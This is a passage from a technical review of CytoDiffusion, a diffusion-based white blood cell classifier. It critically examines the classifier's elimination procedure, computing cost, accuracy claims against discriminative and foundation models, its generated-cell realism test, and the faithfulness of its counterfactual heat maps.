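A thousand measurements for each of ten classes would mean running the network 10,000 times for one cell. CytoDiffusion avoids most of this work by dropping unlikely classes early, using a procedure adapted from Clark and Jaini:

1. The software draws a noise step and a noise pattern at random and adds the noise to the cell's latent.
2. It runs the network once for each class still under consideration and records the weighted errors.
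3. After at least 20 rounds, it compares the errors of the leading class with those of each rival in a paired t-test, and drops any rival for which the p-value is below 0.002.
4. It repeats these steps until one class remains or it has completed 2,000 rounds.

If several classes remain after 2,000 rounds, the one with the lowest average error becomes the label.

A paired t-test works on the differences between two sets of matched measurements. Suppose the first five rounds give these errors:

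| Round | Neutrophil | Eosinophil | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

The mean difference is 0.04 and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.01. The test statistic t (not the noise step) is the mean difference divided by its standard error, 0.04 / (0.01 / √5), or about 8.9. With five rounds, this gives a p-value of about 0.0009, which is below the threshold. The software still keeps "eosinophil" as a candidate because it cannot eliminate any class before round 20.

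Pairing makes the test far more sensitive because each round uses the same noise for both classes. Some noise patterns are harder to predict than others, so the neutrophil errors alone range from 0.18 to 0.31. A hard pattern raises the errors for both classes, and its effect cancels out in the difference. An unpaired test on the same ten numbers gives a statistic of only about 1.3 and a p-value above 0.2, which is no real evidence of a difference. Li and colleagues showed the effect of pairing with a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog. The errors for "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed", a similar white breed, varied widely between noise patterns, but the difference between them varied much less.

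Clark and Jaini tested two ways to reduce the number of measurements, using Imagen, a Google image generator, on photographs in 100 classes. Using the same noise for all classes cut the number about a hundredfold, and early elimination cut it by a further factor of eight to ten. Later systems have kept the shared noise, including the one in *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026).

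The threshold of 0.002 is strict because noise errors do not quite meet the assumptions of a t-test. The software can also test the same pair of classes after every round, which gives noise many chances to remove the correct class and makes the real risk higher than 0.002. Deltadahl and colleagues found that a threshold ten times stricter brought accuracy close to that of the full calculation. They chose 0.002, which gives up a little accuracy for speed.

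In a ten-class model, the easiest cell takes 20 rounds with all ten classes, or 200 runs of the network. If eight classes drop out at round 20 but the neutrophil and eosinophil classes last until round 2,000, the cell takes 4,160 runs, about twenty times as many. The software therefore uses most of its computation on ambiguous cells, which makes sense, but a film full of immature or abnormal cells may take much longer to process than a normal one.

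### Earlier diffusion classifiers and their robustness

Generative classification is much older than diffusion models. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trace it to a statistical method from 1936. For decades it suffered from a lack of good models of complicated data, such as photographs, until diffusion models provided them. In March 2023, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Clark and Jaini at Google DeepMind independently showed how to use diffusion models as classifiers. Both methods could classify everyday photographs without retraining the image generator, by giving it a written description of each class.

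CytoDiffusion takes its main rule, the shared noise and the elimination procedure from this work. The team added the polynomial weighting, the central mask and the class rows, and applied the method to blood cells.

Clark and Jaini also found that diffusion classifiers rely on shape more than ordinary classifiers do. They tested images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Imagen identified the shape in 84.4% of them, compared with 51.6% for CLIP, a widely used discriminative model. Relying more on shape is closer to how people see everyday objects, but it may not be a benefit in haematology, where granule texture distinguishes an eosinophil from a neutrophil.

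Li, Kumar and Pathak provide the most relevant evidence that generative classifiers work better when the hospital changes. They trained models on tissue slides from three hospitals and tested them on slides from a fourth, where staining and preparation could differ. The generative classifier scored 90.8% on the new hospital's slides, compared with 78.3% for a standard discriminative model. The generative model did better on all five of their benchmarks, which also included satellite images and online comments, though they describe the tissue-slide results as noisy.

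Their explanation is that a generative model learns the shortcut along with the other features, but can give the shortcut less weight if the other features match the labels more consistently. This helps only if the training data contain exceptions to the shortcut. The basophils in Raabin-WBC, which all come from one separately photographed film, may include none.

Other tests are less favourable to diffusion classifiers. *CNS-Bench* (2025) added increasing amounts of snow or cartoon styling to photographs. A diffusion classifier's accuracy fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 7 and 5 for two discriminative models, and the gap widened as the changes became more severe. The diffusion classifier was so slow that the researchers tested it on only part of their benchmark.

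*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) tested a faster generative classifier that does not use diffusion. It was no more robust than discriminative models on most of the altered image sets. A diffusion classifier in the same study beat all but one of the discriminative models on sketches. Robustness may therefore come at least partly from training on noisy images, and not only from learning what each class looks like. If so, the usual argument that a generative classifier must account for the whole cell explains only some of CytoDiffusion's behaviour.

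*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) criticises earlier research for measuring accuracy while paying little attention to systematic errors. It also cites evidence that results depend on the type of image and the choice of noise steps.

Pretraining also complicates the comparison. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained all their models from scratch so that none could benefit from extra data. CytoDiffusion was built on Stable Diffusion, which was pretrained on a vast collection of captioned web images, while the discriminative models it was compared with were pretrained on ImageNet, which is far smaller. When CytoDiffusion outperforms them, the cause may be the generative method, the richer pretraining, or both. The team could separate the two effects by training an ordinary classifier on top of Stable Diffusion's network.

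### The computing cost

CytoDiffusion takes about 1.8 seconds on average to classify an image, according to The Pathologist, which does not name the hardware. At that speed, one processor would take 6 minutes to classify the 200 cells of a careful differential count. A laboratory that examined 100 films a day would need 10 hours of processor time, which two processors could complete within a working day.

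CytoDiffusion's slowness is a more serious problem for the team's larger ambition of examining far more cells than a person can. Classifying 5,000 cells from one film would take 2.5 hours on one processor. Cells can be processed independently, so ten processors would finish in 15 minutes, but that is a lot of equipment for one patient's film. This limits how far a laboratory can use larger samples to catch rare blasts.

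CytoDiffusion is reasonably fast for a diffusion classifier. On a consumer graphics card, Li and colleagues' method took 18 seconds to classify a pet photograph and about 1,000 seconds to classify an image from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Favero and colleagues' method took 3.72 seconds per medical image, with 501 measurements, on an A100, a powerful data-centre processor. Clark and Jaini said their method did not produce a practical classifier.

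Deltadahl and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of computation grows with the number of classes, and argue that this matters less in medicine, where there are usually few. CytoData has only ten, but a laboratory that wanted to separate the stages of immature granulocytes would need more. The French collection has 23, which would raise the minimum from 200 runs of the network to 460. Neighbouring stages of development also look alike, so the software would probably need many more rounds to tell them apart.

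The team's proposals for making CytoDiffusion faster are fairly general, and none comes with a target speed or a measured gain. The team points out that the system already uses more computation on difficult images than on easy ones, but the average of 1.8 seconds presumably includes that saving. It suggests models with more compact latents, mainly to learn better representations, though smaller latents would probably also be faster to process. It also calls for greater efficiency without a loss of performance. The University of Cambridge likewise reports that the system needs to be faster.

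In the team's experiments, accuracy barely changed when elimination could begin after 5 rounds instead of 20, though they tested this only on a model trained with 20 images per class. With ten classes, the change would cut the minimum from 200 runs to 50. The average saving would be smaller, because ambiguous cells would still need hundreds of rounds. Fewer rounds would also make the error estimates for eliminated classes less precise, which could harm the anomaly score because it uses the errors of every class.

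Recent research offers other ways to reduce computation. *Noise Matters* (2025) replaces random noise with a pattern optimised on a few labelled images. On ImageNet, the method took about 24% of the time needed to average over five random patterns and was 3.19% more accurate. *BiGain* (2026) compresses the data inside the network and eliminates classes in stages. *Adaptive Routing for Efficient Diffusion Transformer-Based PNI Prediction* (2026) seeks similar savings on MRI scans, where the model only has to decide whether a tumour has invaded nearby nerves. Nobody has yet shown that these savings carry over to blood cells.

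*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) instead uses diffusion models only to help train an ordinary classifier. The resulting classifier runs at normal speed and resists deliberately misleading changes to images better than one trained without diffusion models. A blood cell classifier built this way would not produce a noise error for each class, so it would need other ways to measure confidence and detect unfamiliar cells.

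A laboratory could also run a fast discriminative classifier first and send only the doubtful cells to CytoDiffusion. If a tenth of 5,000 cells were doubtful, the diffusion model would need 15 minutes instead of 2.5 hours. But this plan would rely on the fast classifier to identify the doubtful cells. If it labelled a blast as a lymphocyte with high confidence, that cell would never reach CytoDiffusion.

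## Testing accuracy on known cell types

CytoDiffusion is about as accurate as good discriminative networks when its training and test images come from the same collection. These are the easiest conditions for the system, because the stain, camera and cell types match those in the training images. In the preprint, Deltadahl and colleagues report such tests on CytoData, PBC and the main test set of Raabin-WBC.

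The team trained two discriminative networks for comparison. EfficientNetV2-M is a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and learns how they relate. The table lists each model's accuracy first, then its balanced accuracy.

| Collection | Test images | CytoDiffusion | EfficientNetV2-M | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
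| CytoData | 5,000 | 86.48% / 85.27% | 85.74% / 80.69% | 84.42% / 76.89% |
| PBC | about 1,700 | 99.35% / 99.37% | 99.17% / 99.14% | 98.70% / 98.76% |
| Raabin-WBC | 4,339 | 96.43% / 97.93% | 98.99% / 98.40% | 96.93% / 97.28% |

For CytoData, the team split the labelled images into four parts and trained four models. Each model classified the part left out of its training, so every image counts once in the result.

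### The lead on CytoData

On CytoData, CytoDiffusion misclassified 676 of 5,000 images and EfficientNetV2-M misclassified 713, a difference of 0.74 percentage points in ordinary accuracy. Each score has a 95% margin of error of about one percentage point, so a new sample from the same hospital could reverse their ranking.

A paired comparison would be more sensitive, because both models classified the same images. It would use only the images that one model classified correctly and the other didn't. A difference of 37 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level if there were fewer than about 356 such images. Deltadahl and colleagues don't report how many there were.

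The lead in balanced accuracy is much larger, at 4.58 points. The two measures can differ this way when a model does better mainly on small classes. If one model recognises 21 more cells than another in CytoData's smallest class, which has 103 images, its ordinary accuracy is 0.4 points higher and its balanced accuracy is 2 points higher. If the 21 extra cells were in the largest class, which has 1,425 images, its balanced accuracy would be only 0.15 points higher.

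A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if all ten classes were as small as the smallest, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points, and the gap is more than two and a half times that. Equal priors probably account for some of the gap, since they make the model more likely to assign doubtful cells to rare types. But this normally lowers accuracy on common types, and CytoDiffusion's overall accuracy did not fall. CytoDiffusion probably recognises the rarer types in CytoData better than its two rivals, although the label review, which relied on a diffusion model, may have helped it.

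The preprint gives no accuracy for individual classes, so it doesn't show whether the improvement came from classifying blasts or basophils more accurately. The difference matters to haematologists because a missed blast can delay a diagnosis of leukaemia.

### Near-perfect scores on public collections

On PBC, CytoDiffusion made about 11 errors and EfficientNetV2-M about 14. The highest accuracy that Deltadahl and colleagues list for PBC is 99.72%, from a small network that Hüseyin Fırat published in 2024, though that network's balanced accuracy was lower than CytoDiffusion's. The models make so few errors on PBC that it is hard to tell from these results which is better.

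Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, found the same with 15 other networks. They kept each network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output, using five of PBC's cell types. All the networks scored between 0.98 and 0.997, including those trained only on everyday photographs.

Those scores are macro-F1, a measure that many recent studies use. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of a program's labels for a class that are correct. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum. A program that finds 8 of 10 blasts but also labels 9 normal cells as blasts has a sensitivity of 0.80, a precision of 8/17 and an F1 of 0.59. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all classes, with each class counted equally.

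On Raabin-WBC, CytoDiffusion was the least accurate of the three models the team trained. It made about 155 errors, compared with 44 for EfficientNetV2-M. Mousavi Kouzehkanan and colleagues, who built the collection, had the best earlier result, 99.17%, or about 36 errors. The gap between CytoDiffusion and that result is far too large to be chance. In balanced accuracy the models are close, with CytoDiffusion 0.49 points behind the best earlier result. Misclassifying about two more of the 89 images in the smallest class would make a difference of that size.

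CytoDiffusion's balanced accuracy on Raabin-WBC is higher than its ordinary accuracy, so it must do worse on common cell types than on rare ones. Assigning every type an equal prior would produce that pattern. Freeman says CytoDiffusion matches or exceeds discriminative models on standard tests, while The Pathologist calls its performance comparable, which better describes the preprint's figures.

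Same-source scores can also be too high when one patient's cells appear in both the training and test images, because a model may then recognise features of that patient or slide. Sharma and Tapadiva split PBC by image rather than by patient because the public collections do not consistently identify patients. Deltadahl and colleagues do not describe separating the images by patient either.

The task was harder in a 2026 competition described in *WBCBench 2026* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The organisers supplied 55,012 images of 13 cell types from 493 patients at one institution, and split the data so that no patient's images appeared in more than one part. They also blurred, darkened or otherwise degraded about two thirds of the test images. Of the 101 teams that submitted valid results, the winner reached a macro-F1 of 0.777, and the median was 0.656.

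The ten best entries averaged an F1 of 0.984 on mature neutrophils and 0.871 on blasts, but only 0.498 on promyelocytes and 0.423 on bands. Tian and colleagues think rare classes and ambiguous cells caused more difficulty than damaged images. CytoData merges the immature stages, so its 86% is easier to reach than it would be with 13 types. None of the competition methods Tian and colleagues describe is a diffusion classifier.

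### Learning from 10, 20 or 50 images per class

Some cells are so rare that few laboratories could collect hundreds of examples. In *CytoDINO*, Muminov and Pham (2025) used a collection of 171,373 bone marrow images. Only 47 show a cell type that indicates acute promyelocytic leukaemia, and 8 show abnormal eosinophils. A classifier that needs a thousand examples of each type would not work for such cells.

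To test how well the models learn from few examples, Deltadahl and colleagues set aside 250 images per class for training and 836 per class for testing, across PBC's eight classes. They trained all three models on random subsets of 10, 20, 50 or 150 training images per class, and repeated the procedure five times with new draws. CytoDiffusion did best at every training-set size, and its lead was largest with the fewest images.

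The published version reports a larger advantage than the preprint. In the published abstract, Deltadahl and colleagues give a balanced accuracy of 96.2% for CytoDiffusion and 92.4% for the discriminative model, so CytoDiffusion's error rate was half as high. The preprint's figures were 95.88% and 94.95%, a gap of less than one percentage point. Most of the change comes from the discriminative model's lower score. Neither abstract gives the number of training images behind its figures, so the training sets may have differed in size.

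The experiment used many more labels than those in the training sets. The team saved each CytoDiffusion model at intervals during training and kept the version that scored best on the remaining labelled images, about 8,400 in total. A laboratory with only 80 labelled cells could not choose the stopping point this way. The team also chose versions of the rival models by their validation scores, so this affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between models.

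Training length could matter more. The preprint's general settings for the rival models are 50 passes through the training images, in batches of 16. If the team kept those settings here, a rival with 80 images had only 250 training steps, while CytoDiffusion had 20,000. Diffusion models need many steps because each step covers only one noise level per image, but longer training might have helped the rivals too. CytoDiffusion had another small advantage because the team had fitted its noise weighting on validation images from this experiment.

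The test also differed from a real laboratory in that every class was equally scarce, whereas a hospital might have 3,000 neutrophils and 10 examples of a rare leukaemic cell. PBC contains no blasts. The balanced accuracy on CytoData is more direct evidence about rare types, because its classes differ in size and each model had only about 60 training images for the smallest class.

Diffusion models can generate poor images of cells when trained on few examples. In *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026), models adapted on a small number of blood cell images reproduced the general look of the cells but missed the details of nuclear shape and staining that separate the types. The system in *CytoDiff* (2025), which is separate from CytoDiffusion, had trouble with an uncommon kind of promyelocyte, though adding its synthetic images to the real ones still raised a classifier's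 accuracy. These findings are compatible with CytoDiffusion's results, because a model can find the label that best predicts the noise without being able to draw every detail of the cell.

### The claim of better-than-human accuracy

Simon Deltadahl said in the University of Cambridge's announcement that CytoDiffusion was "slightly better than humans" when the team tested its accuracy. Freeman repeated the remark and described the system as more accurate and reliable than human experts. The university gives no score, number of images or source of reference labels for this comparison. In the published abstract, the claimed advantage over clinical experts is in measuring uncertainty, not accuracy.

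The comparison is probably based on the 200 CytoData images that all six experts labelled. Deltadahl and colleagues used these images to study how each expert's performance varied with confidence, judging each expert against the majority label. They had the data to calculate a score for each expert and for the model on the same images, but the preprint doesn't include these scores.

Even with those scores, 200 images would be too few to establish a slight advantage. A lead of two percentage points would mean four more images classified correctly, but a score of about 86% on 200 images has a margin of error of about five points either way.

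The reference labels would also favour the humans, because each expert's vote helped decide them. If the other five experts split three to two, the sixth can force a tie-break. It would be fairer to score each expert and CytoDiffusion against the majority of the other five.

The other 4,800 images can't show whether CytoDiffusion or the human experts are more accurate, because most of their final labels are simply the original expert's. The original expert's label matches the final one on about 92% of these images, compared with CytoDiffusion's 86.48% on the whole set, but this comparison is biased even further towards the humans.

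The human benchmark also varies between studies. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparative Evaluation of Five Multimodal Large Language Models* that licensed medical technologists scored close to 100% on images from Taiwan's laboratory proficiency tests, where an expert committee had agreed on every answer. In the study by Xu and colleagues, four of the morphologists held junior titles and only three held senior or associate senior ones.

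Xu and colleagues compared software with fifteen morphologists from five hospitals, who had all received the same training in the classification criteria. The morphologists classified the same cells as the software, working alone and without seeing its labels. The claim that CytoDiffusion is more accurate than people needs this kind of experiment, and it remains unproven because neither the preprint nor the published abstract reports anything close to this.

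### Foundation models and vision-language models

EfficientNetV2-M and ViT-B/16 both date from about 2021, and stronger models now exist. Some are foundation models, which learn general features from very large image collections before being adapted to a particular task. DinoBloom, for example, was trained on more than 380,000 images of white blood cells and was part of the winning entry in the WBCBench competition.

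Muminov and Pham built CytoDINO from DINOv3, a general foundation model trained on 1.7 billion images. They retrained a small part of it on bone marrow cells and reached a frequency-weighted F1 of 88.2% over 21 cell types. The best DinoBloom model scored 85.7%, but that figure came from a simple classifier on top of an unchanged network, so the comparison favours CytoDINO. CytoDINO's training gives three times the usual penalty for classifying a malignant or immature cell as normal. CytoDiffusion chooses the cell type with the lowest noise error, so it gives all mistakes equal weight.

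CytoDINO also scored 86.3% on the main Raabin-WBC test set without any training on that collection. CytoDiffusion scored higher, at 96.43%, but it had trained on more than 9,000 Raabin-WBC images.

General vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words, have done much worse. Kukuljan, Dasdelen and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of competence*, asked several of them to name PBC cells from a list of 11 types. GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.22 and Gemini 2.0 scored 0.24, compared with 0.09 for guessing. One labelled example of each type raised the scores to 0.36 and 0.59.

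Further training helped GPT-4o but did not close the gap with DinoBloom:

| Training images per class | GPT-4o, F1 | DinoBloom, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

GPT-4o's written explanations were not a reliable check on its mistakes. An expert rated 30% of the retrained model's explanations for misclassified cells as poor or misleading. In one case the model described a kidney-shaped nucleus as divided into segments, which matched its wrong answer but not the image. The model's stated confidence was also only weakly related to whether it was right.

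Yang and colleagues got somewhat better results on 78 blood film images, some of which showed abnormal red cells or platelets. Gemini 2.0 Flash identified 64.1% correctly and ChatGPT-4o 61.5%, while three other systems scored between 18% and 28%. Accuracy was higher with an open question than with a list of 20 options, and asking the best models to describe the cell before naming it improved their accuracy further. The general models in both studies date from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what newer ones can do.

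*HemBLIP* (van Logtestijn and Manescu, 2026) adapted a vision-language model by training it on images of about 14,000 healthy and leukaemic cells, with descriptions based on expert annotations. The adapted model described cells more accurately than MedGemma, a general medical model.

None of these studies reports a result for CytoDiffusion. DinoBloom would be the most useful comparison, since its developers did not train it on PBC and Kukuljan and colleagues have already tested it with few images. Their scores cannot be compared directly with CytoDiffusion's, because they used 11 cell types instead of 8 and many of the errors were between neighbouring types that the eight-class version merges. A direct test would also matter because the models need different amounts of computation. The DinoBloom version they used is small and processes each image once, whereas CytoDiffusion needs at least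 160 runs of its network per cell in an eight-class model.

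## Checking what the model has learned from the images

Accuracy alone does not show which features of a cell a classifier relies on. To investigate this, Deltadahl and colleagues had a model generate pictures of cells and asked haematologists to tell these from real photographs. They also drew heat maps of the image regions where the model's predictions for two cell types differ.

### Telling generated cells from real ones

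The team trained a model on the PBC and Bodzas collections combined and used it to generate 144 images of cells, an average of 16 for each of nine types. The team then mixed these with 144 real photographs held back from training. Ten haematologists from the research group, with 1 to 34 years of experience, each looked at all 288 images in random order, knowing that half were generated. They judged whether each image was real and named the cell type.

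The experts correctly told real cells from generated ones 52.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.5% to 54.2%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The preprint describes the generated cells as "nearly indistinguishable" from real ones, while the published abstract states that experts "cannot distinguish" them. Healthcare in Europe reports that the experts did no better than chance, and quotes Deltadahl expressing surprise: "These are people who stare at blood cells all day."

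The stronger wording is inconsistent with the team's interval, which lies entirely above 50%. The experts gave about 1,506 correct answers out of 2,880, 66 more than guessing would produce on average. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1.4% of the time.

But this calculation treats the 2,880 answers as independent, although they came from ten people looking at the same 288 images. If one expert can spot a fake by its smudged nucleus, others probably can too. If the correlation between two experts' results on the same image were only 0.1, the interval would be about 1.4 times as wide, running from just under 50% to about 55%. The experts' average advantage over guessing was therefore small and may have been zero.

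Some generated cells could have been obvious fakes even though the experts' average score was close to what guessing would give. If all ten experts had recognised the same 13 generated cells (about one in eleven) and guessed on every other image, the overall score would have been almost the same. Deltadahl and colleagues do not give results for individual images or experts, so readers cannot check whether this happened.

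The test also had no images that the experts were expected to recognise as artificial. In a study of retinal photographs that did include such images, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) showed ophthalmologists and AI researchers three images at a time and asked which one was artificial. They picked out the diffusion model's images 36.3% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. With images from an older method, the ophthalmologists were right 90.4% of the time. This showed that they could do the task, so their failure on the diffusion images is evidence that those images looked realistic.

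Haematologists can do better than chance at telling some generated images from real ones. In *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples*, Eckardt, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) made bone marrow images with a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another tries to detect the fakes. Eight haematologists reached 63% accuracy in a blinded test. CytoDiffusion's result looks good beside this one, though the images and readers differ too much for a direct comparison.

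### Realism and variety

The haematologists classified the generated cells as the intended type 98.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the model links each label to the right general appearance, but the generated cells may also have been unusually easy to classify. None of the morphologists in the study by Xu and colleagues did as well on real cells, although that study used finer categories.

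One likely reason is the guidance scale. At each step of generating a cell image, the software compares the noise predicted with and without the label, and exaggerates the difference. The team used a scale of 5, which in the usual version of the method multiplies the difference by five. High guidance tends to produce clear, typical examples of a class, but with less variety. The experts also classified the 144 real cells. Their accuracy on those would show whether the generated cells were easier to classify, but the preprint does not report it.

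The test cannot show that CytoDiffusion "genuinely learns" the distribution of cell shapes, although Freeman's article for Physics World draws that conclusion from it. A generator that copied its training photographs would pass, and so would one that drew only textbook cells. If one blast in 100 has an unusual shape, for example, a sample of 16 blasts will contain no such cell about 85% of the time, so a generator that never drew one would probably look no different from a perfect one.

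Comparing each generated cell with the most similar training images would reveal copying. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) measured variety by comparing the differences among altered medical images with those among the originals. The images from a generative adversarial network were far more alike than the originals. A similar check on each CytoDiffusion class would reveal more about rare forms than asking experts whether single images look real.

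The team also generated the cells with a different model from the classifiers whose accuracy it reported. This model was not trained on CytoData, had no artefact class, used larger images, and had flipping as its only augmentation. The test shows that the team's approach can produce realistic cells, but it is weaker evidence about any particular classifier.

### How the heat maps work

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for a decision to change. CytoDiffusion's heat maps are meant to mark the parts of a cell that would have to change for the model to choose another type. The software makes one from the noise errors it has already calculated for classification:

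1. In each round, it takes the noise it added and subtracts the noise predicted under each label. It keeps the plus or minus sign at every position instead of squaring the result.
2. It averages these differences over the rounds, which gives one grid for each label.
3. It subtracts the predicted class's grid from the grid of the alternative class.
4. It passes the result through the decoder to produce an image.

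In symbols, with ĉ for the predicted class and c for the alternative:

Δ(c) = average of [ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)]

H(c) = decoder[Δ(c) − Δ(ĉ)]

The map has a plain background colour where both labels lead to the same prediction, because the subtraction gives zero there, and other colours where the predictions differ.

In the team's main example, the model has classified a cell as an eosinophil and the alternative is a neutrophil. The map highlights the granules, which are much finer in a neutrophil. For a change from neutrophil to eosinophil, the map highlights places in the cytoplasm where features would have to be added, but little of the nucleus.

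In a subtler example, the map shows what would have to change for a monocyte to be classified as an immature granulocyte. It highlights the cytoplasm, which is greyish-blue in the monocyte and pinker in the immature granulocyte. Dark spots on the map coincide with the monocyte's clear bubbles (vacuoles), suggesting that these would need to be filled in. A haematologist would point to the same features. The team made such maps for all 56 possible changes from one of PBC's eight types to another, using one cell of each type.

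### What the subtraction leaves out

The maps show where the labels lead to different predictions, but not which prediction was closer to the true noise ε, which is what the classification depends on. The true noise appears in both averages, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving only the difference between the two predictions. The formula therefore does not support Deltadahl and colleagues' description of the maps as an unfiltered view of the model's reasoning.

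Two positions in an eosinophil's latent show the problem:

| | True noise | Predicted as eosinophil | Predicted as neutrophil | Value in the map | Extra squared error for neutrophil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Position B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |

The values at both positions are equally far from zero, but only position A favoured "eosinophil". At position B the two labels did equally badly, so that position did not affect the choice between them. The formula also omits the weights for different noise levels and the central mask, both of which affect the classification. A map could therefore highlight a corner of the image that did not count towards the classifier's score.

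The last step adds another uncertainty because the decoder learned to turn compressed photographs back into photographs, but here it receives a difference between noise predictions. A stronger colour therefore may not mean a proportionally larger difference.

### Other ways to explain a classification

The basic subtraction is older than CytoDiffusion. *InstructEdit* (2023) describes an image editor called DiffEdit that compares the noise predicted under two captions to find which part of a picture to change. For this purpose, DiffEdit only needs to find where the two predictions differ.

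Favero and colleagues went further, using their medical diffusion classifiers to produce complete alternative images. They partly covered a chest X-ray or skin photograph with noise, regenerated it under each label and subtracted the results to map the differences. A doctor can look at the alternative image as well as the map. The team presented the images as examples and did not test whether they helped anyone.

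Discriminative networks usually need a separate method to explain their classifications afterwards. The most common is Grad-CAM, which calculates how strongly each feature in a late layer affects the score for a class and combines the results into a coarse heat map. On an eosinophil, the heat map might colour the whole cytoplasm without showing whether the granules or the background tint mattered. CytoDiffusion's maps can be more specific because they compare two named cell types.

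They also avoid Kelly and colleagues' objection that many counterfactual images use one opaque model to explain another. If a separate generator alters the image, it is hard to know whether the changes reflect the classifier or the generator. In CytoDiffusion, the same network produces both the classification and the map.

### Testing whether a map is faithful

A map can match textbook descriptions and still misrepresent how the model made its decision. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that an unrealistic image that correctly shows what a classifier uses is more useful than a realistic one that does not. For example, if a classifier relies on the background of an image, a good explanation has to show that.

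One common test removes pixels from the image, starting with those the map marks as most important. If the map is faithful, the classifier's confidence should fall faster than when pixels are removed at random. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), the probability the network assigned to its answer averaged 0.081 as pixels were removed in Grad-CAM's order, compared with 0.211 in random order.

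The same test can fail when the evidence is spread across the image. For photographs of diseased leaves in *AgroVisNet* (2026), the average was 0.356 in Grad-CAM's order and 0.225 in random order, so removing the supposedly important pixels had less effect than removing random ones. The leaf filled most of the frame, and enough of its texture remained after those pixels were removed. An eosinophil's granules are also scattered across the cell, so this test alone might be misleading for CytoDiffusion.

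A more direct test is to make the suggested change and classify the image again. Kelly and colleagues did this with 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that classifiers had labelled healthy. They counted a counterfactual as successful only if it changed the label and stayed close to the original image. The diffusion model's counterfactuals often changed the label but altered the image heavily, and some looked like a different patient's scan or lesion. Their own method, which takes pixel values from regions known to drive the classifier, succeeded on 85% of the brain scans within a fairly tight limit on how far the image could differ from the original.

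Even a small edit to an image that changes a model's answer may work because of a quirk in that model. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) therefore checks whether the edited image also changes a second model's answer.

Deltadahl and colleagues report none of these tests, though several would be easy to run. They could smooth away an eosinophil's granules and check whether this lowers the model's score for "eosinophil" more than smoothing an equal area elsewhere does. They could also add a small coloured mark to every eosinophil in a training set and see whether the maps highlight it. The basophils in Raabin-WBC were photographed separately, so those images could be used as a test without any editing. If a model recognises these cells partly by the look of the photograph, a faithful map should highlight the background.

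### Whether explanations help doctors

A faithful map might still not help a busy reader. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations of medical images. Twenty used Grad-CAM and five used counterfactuals. Most studies reported that explanations increased understanding and trust, but about 60% had a high risk of bias, often because they involved fewer than ten clinicians.

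The evidence on whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions is less encouraging. In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The improvement from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Only six of the 51 studies directly tested safety, for instance by including cases where the AI was wrong. Of these, two found that explanations helped and two found that they did harm. In one study, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases where researchers had deliberately made it wrong.

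This risk applies to blood films. If CytoDiffusion labels a blast as a lymphocyte, it can still produce a clear map of how the cell differs from a monocyte, and that map may make the wrong label more convincing.

Ilanchezian and colleagues ran one of the few reader tests of diffusion-based counterfactuals. Five ophthalmologists looked for diabetic eye disease in 20 real and 20 altered retinal images. They graded 81% of the real images and 78% of the altered ones correctly, so the changes were medically meaningful. But the researchers chose altered images that earlier readers had found realistic, and they did not test whether seeing the altered images improved diagnosis. A study of CytoDiffusion's maps would need to compare haematologists' accuracy when they see only the label with their accuracy when they also see the map, and to include cells that the model gets wrong.

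### Training other classifiers on synthetic cells

Generated cells could also serve as training images for cell types that laboratories rarely see. Jan Carreras Boada, Rao Muhammad Umer and Carsten Marr tried this in *CytoDiff* in July 2025. They used a Munich collection of 18,365 white blood cell images from 200 people, half of whom had acute myeloid leukaemia. Four of the collection's 15 classes make up 95% of the images, and some classes have fewer than 20. The researchers adapted Stable Diffusion 2.1 using up to 16 hand-picked photographs per class and a written description of each cell type.

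Adding 5,000 generated cells per class to the training data raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard discriminative network, from 27% to 78%, and that of a classifier based on CLIP from 62% to 77%. The test sets also included generated cells, because the rarest classes had too few photographs, so these gains are less remarkable than they would be on real images alone.

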